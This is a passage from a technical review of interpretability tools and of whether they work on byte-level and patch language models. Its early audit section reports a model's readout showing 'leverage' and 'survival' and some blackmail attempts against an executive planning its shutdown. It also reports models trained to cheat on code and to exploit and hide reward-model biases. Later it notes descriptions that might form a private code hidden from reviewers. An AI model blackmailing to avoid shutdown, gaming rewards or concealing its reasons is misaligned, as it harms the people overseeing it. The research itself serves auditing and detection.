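About 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the vectors, yet they seem to carry much of what the model can report. The researchers split vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance.

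Anthropic also used the lens in alignment audits, which test for harmful behaviour and hidden aims. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 tokens related to tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the main one, since the altered model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs.

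Two further audits used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was given an ordinary request for a credit-card number checker, its readout at the start of the answer included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", while a normal model's included "code", "request" and "prompt". The other had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Its readout repeatedly included "reward" and "bias", even on unrelated questions. These words never appeared in the comparison model's readout, and the logit lens showed neither of them.

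These audits are good evidence that the lens can expose something, but weaker evidence that it would expose a particular danger. Gurnee and colleagues expect that well-practised behaviour could bypass the directions the lens reads. The reviewer, who replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, expects many false positives and would use the lens mainly to generate hypotheses.

Another limit is that the lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts whose names are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection". A byte-level model has this problem with nearly every concept, because almost all names are longer than one byte.

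### One byte for many words

No one appears to have published a test of a vocabulary lens on a byte-level or patch model. The argument that these tools fail on such models is derived from the tools' formulas and the sizes of the matrices involved.

"Spider", "snake" and "seven" all begin with the letter s, which is byte 115. If a flat byte model is answering the question about webs and a middle layer has computed "spider", the logit lens could at most rank "s" first, and it would do the same for "snake" or "seven". It might not even rank "s" first, because at the end of a word the next byte is usually a space regardless of which word follows.

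A list of 12,700 common English words averages nearly 490 words per first letter. (Gurnee and colleagues compiled a list of about that size for another purpose.) The problem can be worse in other scripts. In one of the Anthropic examples, the model answers a question in Chinese about the opposite of 小 ("small"). The answer is 大 ("big"), but both characters start with byte 229, which is not a character by itself. The nearly 21,000 characters in Unicode's main Chinese block share only six first bytes.

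In an audit, "fake", "fraud" and "fictional" would all appear as "f", as would "function" and "friend". "Secretly" would look the same as "safe", and "reward" the same as "request". An auditor might notice that the letters differed between a normal model and a dishonest one, but could not tell that the difference concerned dishonesty.

Direct logit attribution is still exact when a model outputs bytes, but it can answer fewer questions. It can still divide the logit difference between "s" and "a" among the model's components, which may stand in for the difference between "spider" and "ant". But "spider" and "snake" start with the same byte and so use the same unembedding row, which makes every component's contribution to their difference zero. The words first differ at the second byte, "p" versus "n", after the model has already written "s". The difference there may be attributed to an attention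 head that only copied a choice made several bytes earlier.

### Directions that no output row can read

The loss can also be counted in dimensions. Take a byte-level model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Its unembedding matrix has 256 rows, one per byte value, and 256 rows can distinguish at most 256 independent directions. That leaves at least

$$4096 - 256 = 3840$$

independent directions $d$ for which $W_U d = 0$. Adding any amount of such a direction to the normalized vector changes no score at all. If it enters before normalization, it can change the common scale $r$ and so make all the scores larger or smaller together, but their order stays the same. A model like Bolmo, with 512 output symbols, would have at least 3,584 such directions at the same width.

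Subword models have far more vocabulary rows than hidden dimensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 rows for 1,600 dimensions, and the gpt-oss models also have many times more rows than dimensions. The rows can therefore span the whole hidden space, so every direction can affect the score of some token.

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are learned, but the matrices they read through, $W_U A_\ell$ and $W_U J_\ell$, still have 256 rows. Training can therefore change which directions a lens reads at a given layer, but not how many.

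At the last layer this hardly matters, because only the output matrix still uses the vector. In the middle of the network, later layers can read all 4,096 dimensions, and attention can carry their contents to later positions. If the contents were spread evenly over all directions, the lens would read one sixteenth of them.

The count sets a ceiling, though, and doesn't measure how much useful information lies above it. In Claude, the few active lens directions also account for only a small part of the vectors, and that was the interesting part. In a subword model, the Jacobian lens benefits most from having many directions to choose from. It can describe a vector with about 25 directions from a vocabulary far larger than the number of dimensions, so each direction can stand for something specific. In a byte model, 25 of the 256 directions would cover a large part of the letters, digits and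 punctuation marks in ordinary English.

### Averaging over the future gives letters

The Jacobian lens covers all later bytes, not only the next one, but it averages over their positions and so discards their order. A vector that raises the chance of "spider" later in the text should raise "s", "p", "i", "d", "e" and "r", but so should a vector that raises the chance of "prides", which has the same six letters.

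A deeper problem is that each direction in a byte model would mostly represent a letter rather than a concept. In a subword model, the places where "spider" is a likely next token mostly have spiders in common, so averaging over them cancels the details of each text and leaves something close to the concept. The places where "s" is a likely next byte include the start of "snake", the middle of "listen" and the end of "legs", which share only that letter. The future positions that give the Jacobian lens its advantage in subword models would blur the readout here.

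Taking separate averages for the next byte, the byte after that, and so on could recover the spelling of a word the model is about to write. This would help much less with "spider" in the question about webs, because the model never writes "spider", so the word has no fixed distance from the vector that represents it.

Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, a subword model, a middle-layer vector's influence is spread very unevenly across positions. Much of it falls on the same position or ones close by, and much of the rest involves a few key positions that affect many others or collect influence from them. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of position pairs raised the number of correctly recovered middle steps from 18.7 to 22.1. If influence in a byte-level model spans equally few positions, most of it would end within the current word or the next one, which would strengthen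 the tendency towards letters. This inference is uncertain because a byte-level model might also have key positions and use them to carry whole words.

### Patch models have no matrix to borrow

In a patch model, the matrix that scores bytes takes only the local decoder's vectors as input, and these can differ in length from those of the global model. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) defines separate vector lengths for the local and global parts of the BLT. In HAT, an output matrix made for byte vectors of 1,024 numbers can't multiply patch vectors of 4,096.

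Equal widths would not be enough to make the logit lens work on patch vectors. The lens works because every layer adds to the same vector, which the output matrix finally converts into token scores. A patch vector must first pass through the decoder, which is nonlinear and also receives byte vectors from the encoder. Each global output also has to help predict every byte in a patch, such as the seven bytes of "(space)spider". Whether it should lead to "s", "p" or "r" depends on the bytes already written, so no single list of byte scores can represent it correctly. Models converted from subword models may be a partial exception, because the original model's unembedding matrix still exists.

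A Jacobian can be computed through nonlinear components. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, computes derivatives from the image encoder through a connecting module and an entire language model. The same method would give a patch model an average matrix from patch vectors to final byte vectors, 1,024 by 4,096 for HAT. But that average would mix cases where a patch vector makes "s" more likely with cases where it makes "p" more likely, and the last step would still have 256 rows.

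Another option is to run the decoder on a vector from the middle of the global model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) does something similar with Huginn, a model that repeats the same layers several times and then applies two closing transformer blocks. The paper's "coda lens" sends intermediate vectors through those blocks before scoring them. In a patch model, however, the decoder would also need bytes as input, and one pass would still produce only one byte.

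### A difference of degree

Subword lenses already have a milder form of these problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the restriction to tokens as a limitation of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome it. On this view, bytes would worsen an existing weakness without adding a new one.

Gurnee and colleagues found good evidence for this weakness using 126 questions whose middle step was a word of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens worked well for single-token words, but its success rate fell sharply for words with more tokens. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The lens's best result for "photosynthesis" was "phot", and its result for "blackmail" was "black". Swapping the directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer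 about the composer's nationality.

Numbers may be affected too. Many models split them into digits, so "22" often has no token of its own, though the reviewer thinks models probably have a direction for it. Anthropic's exchange tests succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts with countries at normal strength, and in none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues say the number words may have failed because of a mismatch with the vocabulary, or because the model handles small numbers by a route the lens doesn't read.

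Studies of other languages need similar adjustments. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, where pieces of romanized words were legible. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold to reduce false matches.

A token that is only part of a word is already ambiguous, but a single byte is much more so. "Phot" leaves a reader with a handful of candidate words, while "p" leaves hundreds. The loss would also vary by language. It would be small where a tokenizer already breaks words into single characters or bytes, and largest for English, because the words that made Anthropic's audits readable, such as "fake", "leverage" and "reward", are common English words.

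### What a test could settle

Wang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on where a flat byte model keeps its information. In their 1-billion-parameter model, attention gathered near the ends of words even when the model was copying English words with the spaces removed, and several consecutive output bytes attended to the same position. They then replaced the separate byte vectors in 7 of the 28 layers with averages over runs of about four bytes. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining, while the same change badly damaged a subword model of equal size.

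This fits the idea that byte-level models build vectors for whole words or word pieces. If so, the information that a subword lens would be used to label is still there, and only the label is missing. But Wang and colleagues didn't try to read those vectors as text, so their contents remain a guess.

A direct test would take fairly little work. Anthropic has released its code and test questions, and its researchers found that ten short texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the older lenses. Olmo 3 and Bolmo are a natural pair for comparing a subword model with a patch model, and the models of Wang and colleagues would allow the same comparison for flat byte models. If the derivation is right, the byte-level readouts will be mostly letters, and the readout for "spider" will be hard to tell from the one for "snake". A byte-level lens that reliably separated the two would show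 that the derivation is missing something.

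## Ways to read a model that has no word list

A subword model's unembedding matrix provides candidate words for reading a hidden vector and a way to score them. For a byte-level model, researchers would have to get both from elsewhere, and several existing methods could provide them. Published tests of these methods cover only subword models, so researchers have to infer how useful they would be for byte-level models from how the methods work.

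### Letting the decoder spell the word

A patch model already has a component that turns vectors into strings. The local decoder normally receives the output of the global model's last layer and writes the next patch byte by byte. A researcher could give it a vector from a middle layer instead and let it write until the patch ends. This takes nothing from a fixed vocabulary. It also avoids the problem that no single list of byte scores can represent a whole patch, because the decoder produces a new list after each byte. The probability of a string $s$ with bytes $b_1, \ldots, b_n$, given the vector $h$, is

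$$P(s \mid h) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(b_k \mid b_{<k}, h)$$

A ranked list of strings requires a search. Suppose the decoder gives "ant" a probability of 30%, "snake" 20% and "spider" 15%, and no other likely word begins with "a" or "s". Always choosing the most likely next byte produces "snake", because "s" has a probability of 35% and "a" has 30%. Beam search, which keeps several partial strings at once, would find "ant".

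A more serious problem is that the decoder is itself a small language model. After "spi" it may write "der" because that is a common way to finish the word, whatever the vector contains. It also receives byte vectors directly from the encoder, so it can guess from the preceding text. As a control, the researcher could run the decoder a second time with an average patch vector $\bar h$ and rank strings by the difference:

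$$\log P(s \mid h) - \log P(s \mid \bar h)$$

If "spider" has a probability of 2% with the real vector and 0.01% with the average one, the real vector makes it 200 times as likely. A common word like "the" scores near zero if it is about equally likely in both runs.

The decoder has only been trained on last-layer outputs, so it may turn vectors from earlier layers into nonsense, as happens with the logit lens. An average Jacobian from a middle layer to the last layer of the global model could help. In HAT, this would be a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and the decoder could spell out the vector produced by multiplying a middle-layer vector by it. The average would run over whole patches, so it would not mix places where "spider" is likely to come next with every other place where "s" is likely to come next. But the decoder is nonlinear and may not produce anything sensible from an averaged vector.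 Flat byte models have no separate decoder, so this method does not apply to them.

### Putting the old matrix back

A byteified model comes from a model that had a word list. Bolmo's developers dropped Olmo 3's output matrix, but that matrix is still public and has the same width as the vectors in Bolmo's global model. A researcher can therefore score those vectors against Olmo's tokens:

$$z = W_U^{\text{Olmo}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

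Right after the first stage of conversion, this should work almost as well as it does in Olmo. The global model is still Olmo's, and the new encoder has learned to imitate the old token vectors, so the later layers should produce nearly the same output as before. Bolmo's patches also match Olmo's tokens almost everywhere, so the vectors line up one to one there. For the same reasons, a tuned lens or Jacobian lens fitted to Olmo should also work on Bolmo at this stage.

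The second stage weakens this argument because the global model is no longer frozen and neither of the remaining loss terms involves the old matrix. If the global model and the decoder rotated their shared coordinates together, the predicted bytes would stay the same, but reading the global model with the old matrix would produce gibberish. Training starts from the old coordinates, so partial drift seems more likely than complete drift, but this is a guess.

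Other converted models keep the old coordinates for varying lengths of time. Hwang and colleagues also built an H-Net around a frozen Llama backbone. Its layers can't drift, so any mismatch must come from the vectors that enter them. Some distilled byte-level models start by reading bytes but generating tokens, and learn to generate bytes later. In the first phase the old matrix is still the model's output layer, so the logit lens works as usual. HAT has had more opportunity to drift than Bolmo because its freeze was short and its training was longer. Its whole-word patches also often don't match Llama's tokens, so the old matrix could at best yield the first token of the next word.

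Researchers could easily measure drift at the last layer by comparing the probability the old matrix gives a token with the probability the decoder gives the same string followed by the end of the patch. Bolmo's first stage trains these two to agree, so a gap in the finished model would show how far it has moved. If the gap is large, researchers could run Olmo and Bolmo on the same text and fit a linear map from one set of vectors to the other. The result would still be limited by the old vocabulary, which has no single entry for "photosynthesis", for example. The method also wouldn't work for models trained on bytes from the start, and it would be much less useful if developers lengthened the patches.

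### A direction for each phrase

Researchers can also derive a direction for a concept from how the model processes text about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced two such tools, the Template Lens and the Oracle Lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, from Tsinghua University, adds the Concept Lens, which needs less compute, and compares it with the Template Lens.

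The Template Lens needs a list of phrases chosen in advance. In the Tsinghua version, the researchers generated 200 text openings for each phrase, all of which the phrase would naturally continue. They ran the model on these openings and collected the vectors at the last position. The direction for phrase $w$ is

$$t_\ell(w) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_\ell(w) - \mu_\ell)$$

where $\mu_\ell(w)$ is the average vector for that phrase, $\mu_\ell$ is the average over all phrases, and $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance of the vectors. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. None of this depends on a tokenizer, so it should work on bytes with little change. The weakness is the list. The researchers used 38,400 common phrases, three times as many as in the original version,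 and these included only 25.7% of the concepts in their test. Preparing the list took 20 to 30 hours on an A100 graphics processor and up to $2,000 in fees for generated text.

The Oracle Lens doesn't need a word list. It trains one model to propose phrases from a vector and another to turn phrases into directions. The Tsinghua researchers estimate that this would take 2,000 to 4,000 processor hours for a single layer.

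The Concept Lens uses the model under study for both jobs. One test prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model has to think of a black hole, and in Llama-3.1-8B the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. The Concept Lens goes from there to "black hole" in two stages:

1. The proposal stage takes high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens. It puts each one into a prompt together with the source text, and the model completes it, for example from "black" to "black hole".
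2. The scoring stage puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It collects the vectors $h_t$ at selected positions in that unrelated statement, subtracts the usual vector $\mu_t$ for each position, and takes a weighted average:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t)$$

It then ranks the candidates by how closely their directions agree with the source vector $h$, after passing both through the average Jacobian $J$ and the model's final normalization $N$:

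$$\cos\big(N(J v_C),\, N(J h)\big)$$

If the two vectors come from different layers, an extra step first converts the candidate's direction to the source layer.

This comparison does not use the unembedding matrix, so both vectors keep their full width and the byte-level model's limit of 256 readable directions does not apply. In a flat byte model, the last-layer vectors may mostly concern the next letter, so comparing middle-layer vectors directly might work better.

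The researchers tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts, each with an unstated middle concept of two to four tokens. The Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it used the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when it used the R-lens, a variant that computes the derivatives differently. The Template Lens did so for 21.7%. All these figures are generous because a phrase counted if it reached the top ten at any layer in a wide middle band. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a further improvement. Their J++ lens groups similar vectors, fits a Jacobian to each group, and largely discards groups that give poor readouts. In a byte model, discarding these groups might help to remove positions in the middle of words.

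Most of the Concept Lens's failures came from the proposal stage. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts. To check that the scoring depended on the source vector, they fixed the candidates, chose one layer per model, and swapped in the vector from a different prompt. The top-ten rate fell from 60–87% to about 10% or less.

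The most encouraging result for bytes comes from a test on 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. The researchers split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", derived a direction from the pieces, and looked for the closest match among the 500 words' own Jacobian-lens directions. The closest match was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, while simpler methods, such as averaging the directions of the two pieces, were right in at most 66.8%. So the model can assemble a recognizable concept from pieces it would not normally receive. However, "airport" takes seven pieces in bytes, and a byte-level model has no single-token directions to check the result against. The Concept Lens also uses 300 single-token words to set its weights $\alpha_t$, so a byte-level version would need another reference, perhaps Template Lens directions for a few hundred words.

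Many more words share a first byte than share a first token, so the scoring stage would have to distinguish between them. On 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, the scoring stage favoured the right concept for both prompts in only 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model. A lens that relied on the first token would have failed on all 37.

The directions also influence the models' answers. When the researchers replaced one concept's direction with another's, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one dropped out in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 9.8% for the Template Lens.

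Only the proposal stage needs a first-token clue. In a byte-level model the clue for "black hole" would shrink to "b", which is nearly useless. The researchers tested what happens with no clue at all, when the model proposes concepts from the source text alone. These are the top-ten rates with the R-lens, in percent:

| Model | With first-token clue | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.3 |
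| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8 | 55.3 |

The average falls from 54.5% to 47.2%, so a byte-level version could lose the clue and still be useful. But this test's prompts were written to point to the missing concept. In an audit, the source text may give no hint of what the auditor is looking for. For example, a request for a credit-card number checker does not suggest "fraud". Auditors could get around this by scoring their own list of worrying phrases, since the scoring stage accepts any text.

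Phrases can also convey things that single words can't. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to two versions of a logic puzzle, one of them contradictory, but the readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory version and "youngest person" for the other.

### Asking for a description

Patchscopes and SelfIE prompt a language model to describe a vector. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with the one under study, and lets the model continue. The output can be a phrase or several sentences. Both methods need only a place to insert the vector, not a word list or any training. In a patch model, that place could be a patch position in the global model.

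A fluent description may be wrong, however. *Faithful-Patchscopes*, a 2026 study cited in the Tsinghua paper, found that familiar word associations can override what the vector contains. If a text described a purple carrot, for instance, the model might interpret the carrot's vector and say the carrot was orange. Byte-level models learn the same associations from the same kinds of text, so they would probably have this problem too.

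Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a vector $h$ in place of one input vector and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

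$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text leading up to each vector. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the vectors. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

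The training goal does not require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions have helped to explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

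They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. In one test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always chose an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's own vector. This made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't specify odd or even numbers, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used.

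Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In a flat byte model, neighbouring positions usually belong to the same word, so repetition between them would be weaker evidence that a claim is true. Auditors would have to look for claims that recur across several words.

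The method doesn't require tokens. Both models could read and write bytes, although a flat byte model would take about four times as many steps to write the descriptions. Another option with a byteified model is to have the original subword model describe the global model's vectors. How well this worked would depend on how far the vectors had drifted, as with the old output matrix.

### Labels from examples

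A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a vector into a small number of parts, called features, without using words at all. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and approximates each vector with a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or a language model works out what those passages have in common. If they are about tarantulas, webs and house spiders, the label might be "spiders".

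This works almost unchanged for bytes, because the passages are readable text whatever units the model uses. Bytes do add a risk of confusing a feature for the letters "spider" with a feature for the animal. Passages that use "arachnid" or describe a spider without naming it would help researchers tell the two apart. In a patch model, researchers would also have to choose between byte vectors and patch vectors, and that choice matters for tracing circuits.

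Passages that activate a feature show when it is active, but not what it makes the model more likely to write. In a subword model, a vocabulary lens can suggest this by listing the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. This lens doesn't work on a model with no word list, but researchers could add the direction to the model's vectors and compare the texts it writes with and without the change. This is slower, but it measures the effect directly.

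The same labelling works for single neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using automated descriptions, Jacobian-lens readouts and the passages that activated each neuron most. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. Because the selection relied partly on lens readouts, these results don't show how well passages and descriptions would work alone.

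SAE features can also miss concepts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it's hard to predict which ones the learned directions will cover. They add that a feature can be difficult to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents prose descriptions as a way to avoid this further interpretation.

Prose descriptions are also closest to everyday use in safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is giving more attention to such work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already bases some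 monitors on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

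## Tracing computation when positions are bytes or patches

Lenses and descriptions suggest what a vector contains at one point in the network. Circuit analysis follows that information through the model, from the attention head that copied it to the later layers that used it. A circuit is a small set of components and connections sufficient for a particular task. Most methods for finding circuits compare two runs of a model position by position, so the positions have to correspond. In a subword model, researchers can usually arrange this by choosing words that split into the same number of tokens.

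### Comparing two runs token by token

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a bottle of milk to", and traced this behavior to 26 attention heads in seven groups. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the model detects the repeated name, and a late group of heads then attends to the other name and copies it to the last position.

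The main tool for such work is activation patching, which is unrelated to byte patches. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, stores the vectors from the first run, and then repeats the second run with one vector replaced by its stored counterpart. Suppose the first prompt contains "Tom gave" and the answer is "Mary", while the second contains "Mary gave" and the answer is "Tom". If inserting one head's output from the first run into the second changes the answer back to "Mary", that output was sufficient for the original answer. Inserting vectors from the second run into the first shows which ones were necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these two directions denoising and noising, respectively.

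This assumes that the ninth position has the same role in both runs. Researchers therefore usually make the second prompt by replacing key tokens with similar ones and keeping the length the same. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines this method. In the GPT-2 experiment, each name is a single token, so swapping names doesn't change the positions of the other tokens.

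Other tools also depend on token positions. An attention map has one row and one column per token. A probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a hidden vector, usually reads one token's vector at a time, as does a sparse autoencoder. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), for example, the strength of each sparse autoencoder feature measures its presence at a given token.

### One extra letter

In bytes, "Tom" has three positions and "Mary" has four. The original prompt is 65 bytes long, and changing the second "Tom" to "Mary" makes it 66. With fixed four-byte patches, the first nine patches are identical, and the next seven look like this:

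| Patch | "Tom gave" | "Mary gave" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (space)Tom | (space)Mar |
| 11 | (space)gav | y(space)ga |
| 12 | e(space)a(space) | ve(space)a |
| 13 | bott | (space)bot |
| 14 | le(space)o | tle(space) |
| 15 | f(space)mi | of(space)m |
| 16 | lk(space)t | ilk(space) |

No patch after the name has the same contents in both runs. But both runs have 16 full patches and one partial patch, so software that only checks the number of patches would report no error. Copying patch 11 from the second run into the first would replace "(space)gav" with "y(space)ga". If the answer changed, the cause could be either the name or the garbled text.

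HAT's word rules avoid this in the global model. Both prompts have 15 word patches, and "gave" is the tenth in each. In the local encoder and decoder, however, every byte after the name still shifts by one position, as in a flat byte model. In BLT and H-Net, patch boundaries depend on context, so a different name could change the number of patches and shift boundaries in the rest of the sentence.

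Existing software does not solve the problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, compares preferred and rejected answers of different lengths. It cuts the stored vectors from one run to the length of the other and copies them position by position. In the example, this would pair the "g" of "gave" with the space before it.

### Lining the runs up again

The simplest fix is to choose words with the same number of bytes. "Mary" and "John" have four each, while "José" has five because of the accent. This is enough for flat models and fixed patches. With BLT or H-Net, the researcher must also check that the boundaries fall in the same places and discard pairs where they don't.

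Another repair is to align the runs by stretches of text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a version of this for subword models. They assign each stretch a role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then estimate the importance of every connection between two token positions and add up the scores between each pair of roles:

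$$g(s_1 \to s_2) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{i \in s_1,\; j \in s_2} g_x(i \to j)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, and $g_x(i \to j)$ estimates the change in the model's answer when the connection from position $i$ to position $j$ takes its value from the other run. Roles can be defined by characters instead of tokens, so a name can have one role whether it is three or four bytes long.

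This lines up different examples with each other, but not the two runs within an example. Computing $g_x$ requires subtracting one run's vector from the other's, and "Tom" has only three bytes, so it has no fourth vector to subtract from the one for the "y" in "Mary". A researcher could compare the last bytes of the two names, or the average vectors over each name. Adding scores also lets positive and negative ones cancel. When Haklay and colleagues allowed cancellation on the name task in GPT-2 small, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% between different samples of prompts. Bytes give about four times as many positions, so there are more chances for scores to cancel.

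In some patch models, a researcher can also set the boundaries by hand. A public version of BLT-1B accepts a list of patch lengths, so "Tom" and "Mary" could each get exactly one patch. But moving a boundary can change the answer. In *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) took worked solutions to school maths problems and removed the patch boundary at the start of the final answer. Given the correct preceding text, BLT-1B then predicted 78.3% of the answers exactly, down from 97.0%. Anyone who sets boundaries by hand therefore needs a control run with the new boundaries and no inserted vectors.

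Researchers can also work from a single text by adding random noise to the vectors of the name, then restoring the original vectors one at a time. This keeps the byte count the same, but the noise could still move boundaries in a model like H-Net, which computes them from the encoder's vectors. The results may differ from those of a name swap. In subword models, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 in a test of factual recall, and that the peak disappeared when the researchers replaced tokens instead.

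No alignment of positions across inputs works for every task. If a model counts how often a letter occurs, for example, the relevant positions differ from one input to the next. *InversionView* (2024) points out that using a single circuit for all inputs then hides the role of position, while using a separate circuit for each input means someone must still work out what the circuits have in common. In a byte-level model, the relevant positions also vary between inputs for many spelling tasks.

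### Where flat byte models gather information

If two five-letter words are each a single token, the attention between them fills one cell of a token-level model's attention map, but 25 cells in a byte-level model. Results from the flat models of Wang and colleagues suggest that attention is spread unevenly over these cells. Circuits would be very hard to trace if it were spread evenly.

Their copying test used ten phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". The researchers prompted a 1-billion-parameter byte model to copy each phrase and included the copy in the prompt. For each copied byte, they measured the attention to each byte of the original, averaged over the phrases and the heads in a layer. In the middle layers, attention gathered near word ends, as mentioned earlier. This pattern persisted when the researchers removed the spaces and when they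 put vertical bars, semicolons or "and" between the words.

These maps show only part of the computation, because about three in four of the model's layers are recurrent and produce no attention map of this kind. But studies of other designs found something similar. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) trained character-level recurrent networks on text without spaces and found single units whose activity peaked mostly at word boundaries. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed subword models one character at a time and found that the models rebuilt word-level vectors internally. Interventions on those vectors gave evidence that the models use them.

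The compression test by Wang and colleagues, in which some layers ran on averages over about four bytes, temporarily turned the byte model into a patch model. A smaller byte model with 200 million parameters marked the bytes it found hardest to predict, and these divided the prompt into spans. After the compressed layers, each byte got back its own earlier vector $h_i$, plus the change $\Delta$ that the layers had made to the latest completed span:

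$$\hat h_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

Here $j(i)$ is the last span that ends at or before byte $i$. The seven layers that tolerated compression were layers 21 to 27 of 28. The tests covered spelling, knowledge and image understanding. Compressing earlier layers hurt performance more, though it began to recover when the compressed section started around layer 17. The subword model did badly with almost any choice of layers.

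The contrast with the subword model is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tests merged about four positions, which are roughly four letters in the byte model but four whole tokens in the subword model. Averaging "the", "store", "Tom" and "gave" should lose more information than averaging the letters of "gave". The researchers also compressed only the prompt and left each newly generated byte as a separate span.

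In the byte model's late layers, a researcher could probably study one vector per span instead of one per byte, which would make attention maps about 16 times smaller. Judging by the attention maps, that vector could be the one at the end of each word, but the compression test used averages, so it doesn't show that the last vector alone would be enough.

### Byte-level attention and spelling

A patch model runs most of its layers on patches, which raises the question of which computations must still run at every byte. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models from scratch in which the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer could run either at every byte or only once per word, with words marked by spaces. The smaller models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and were trained on a billion words of text.

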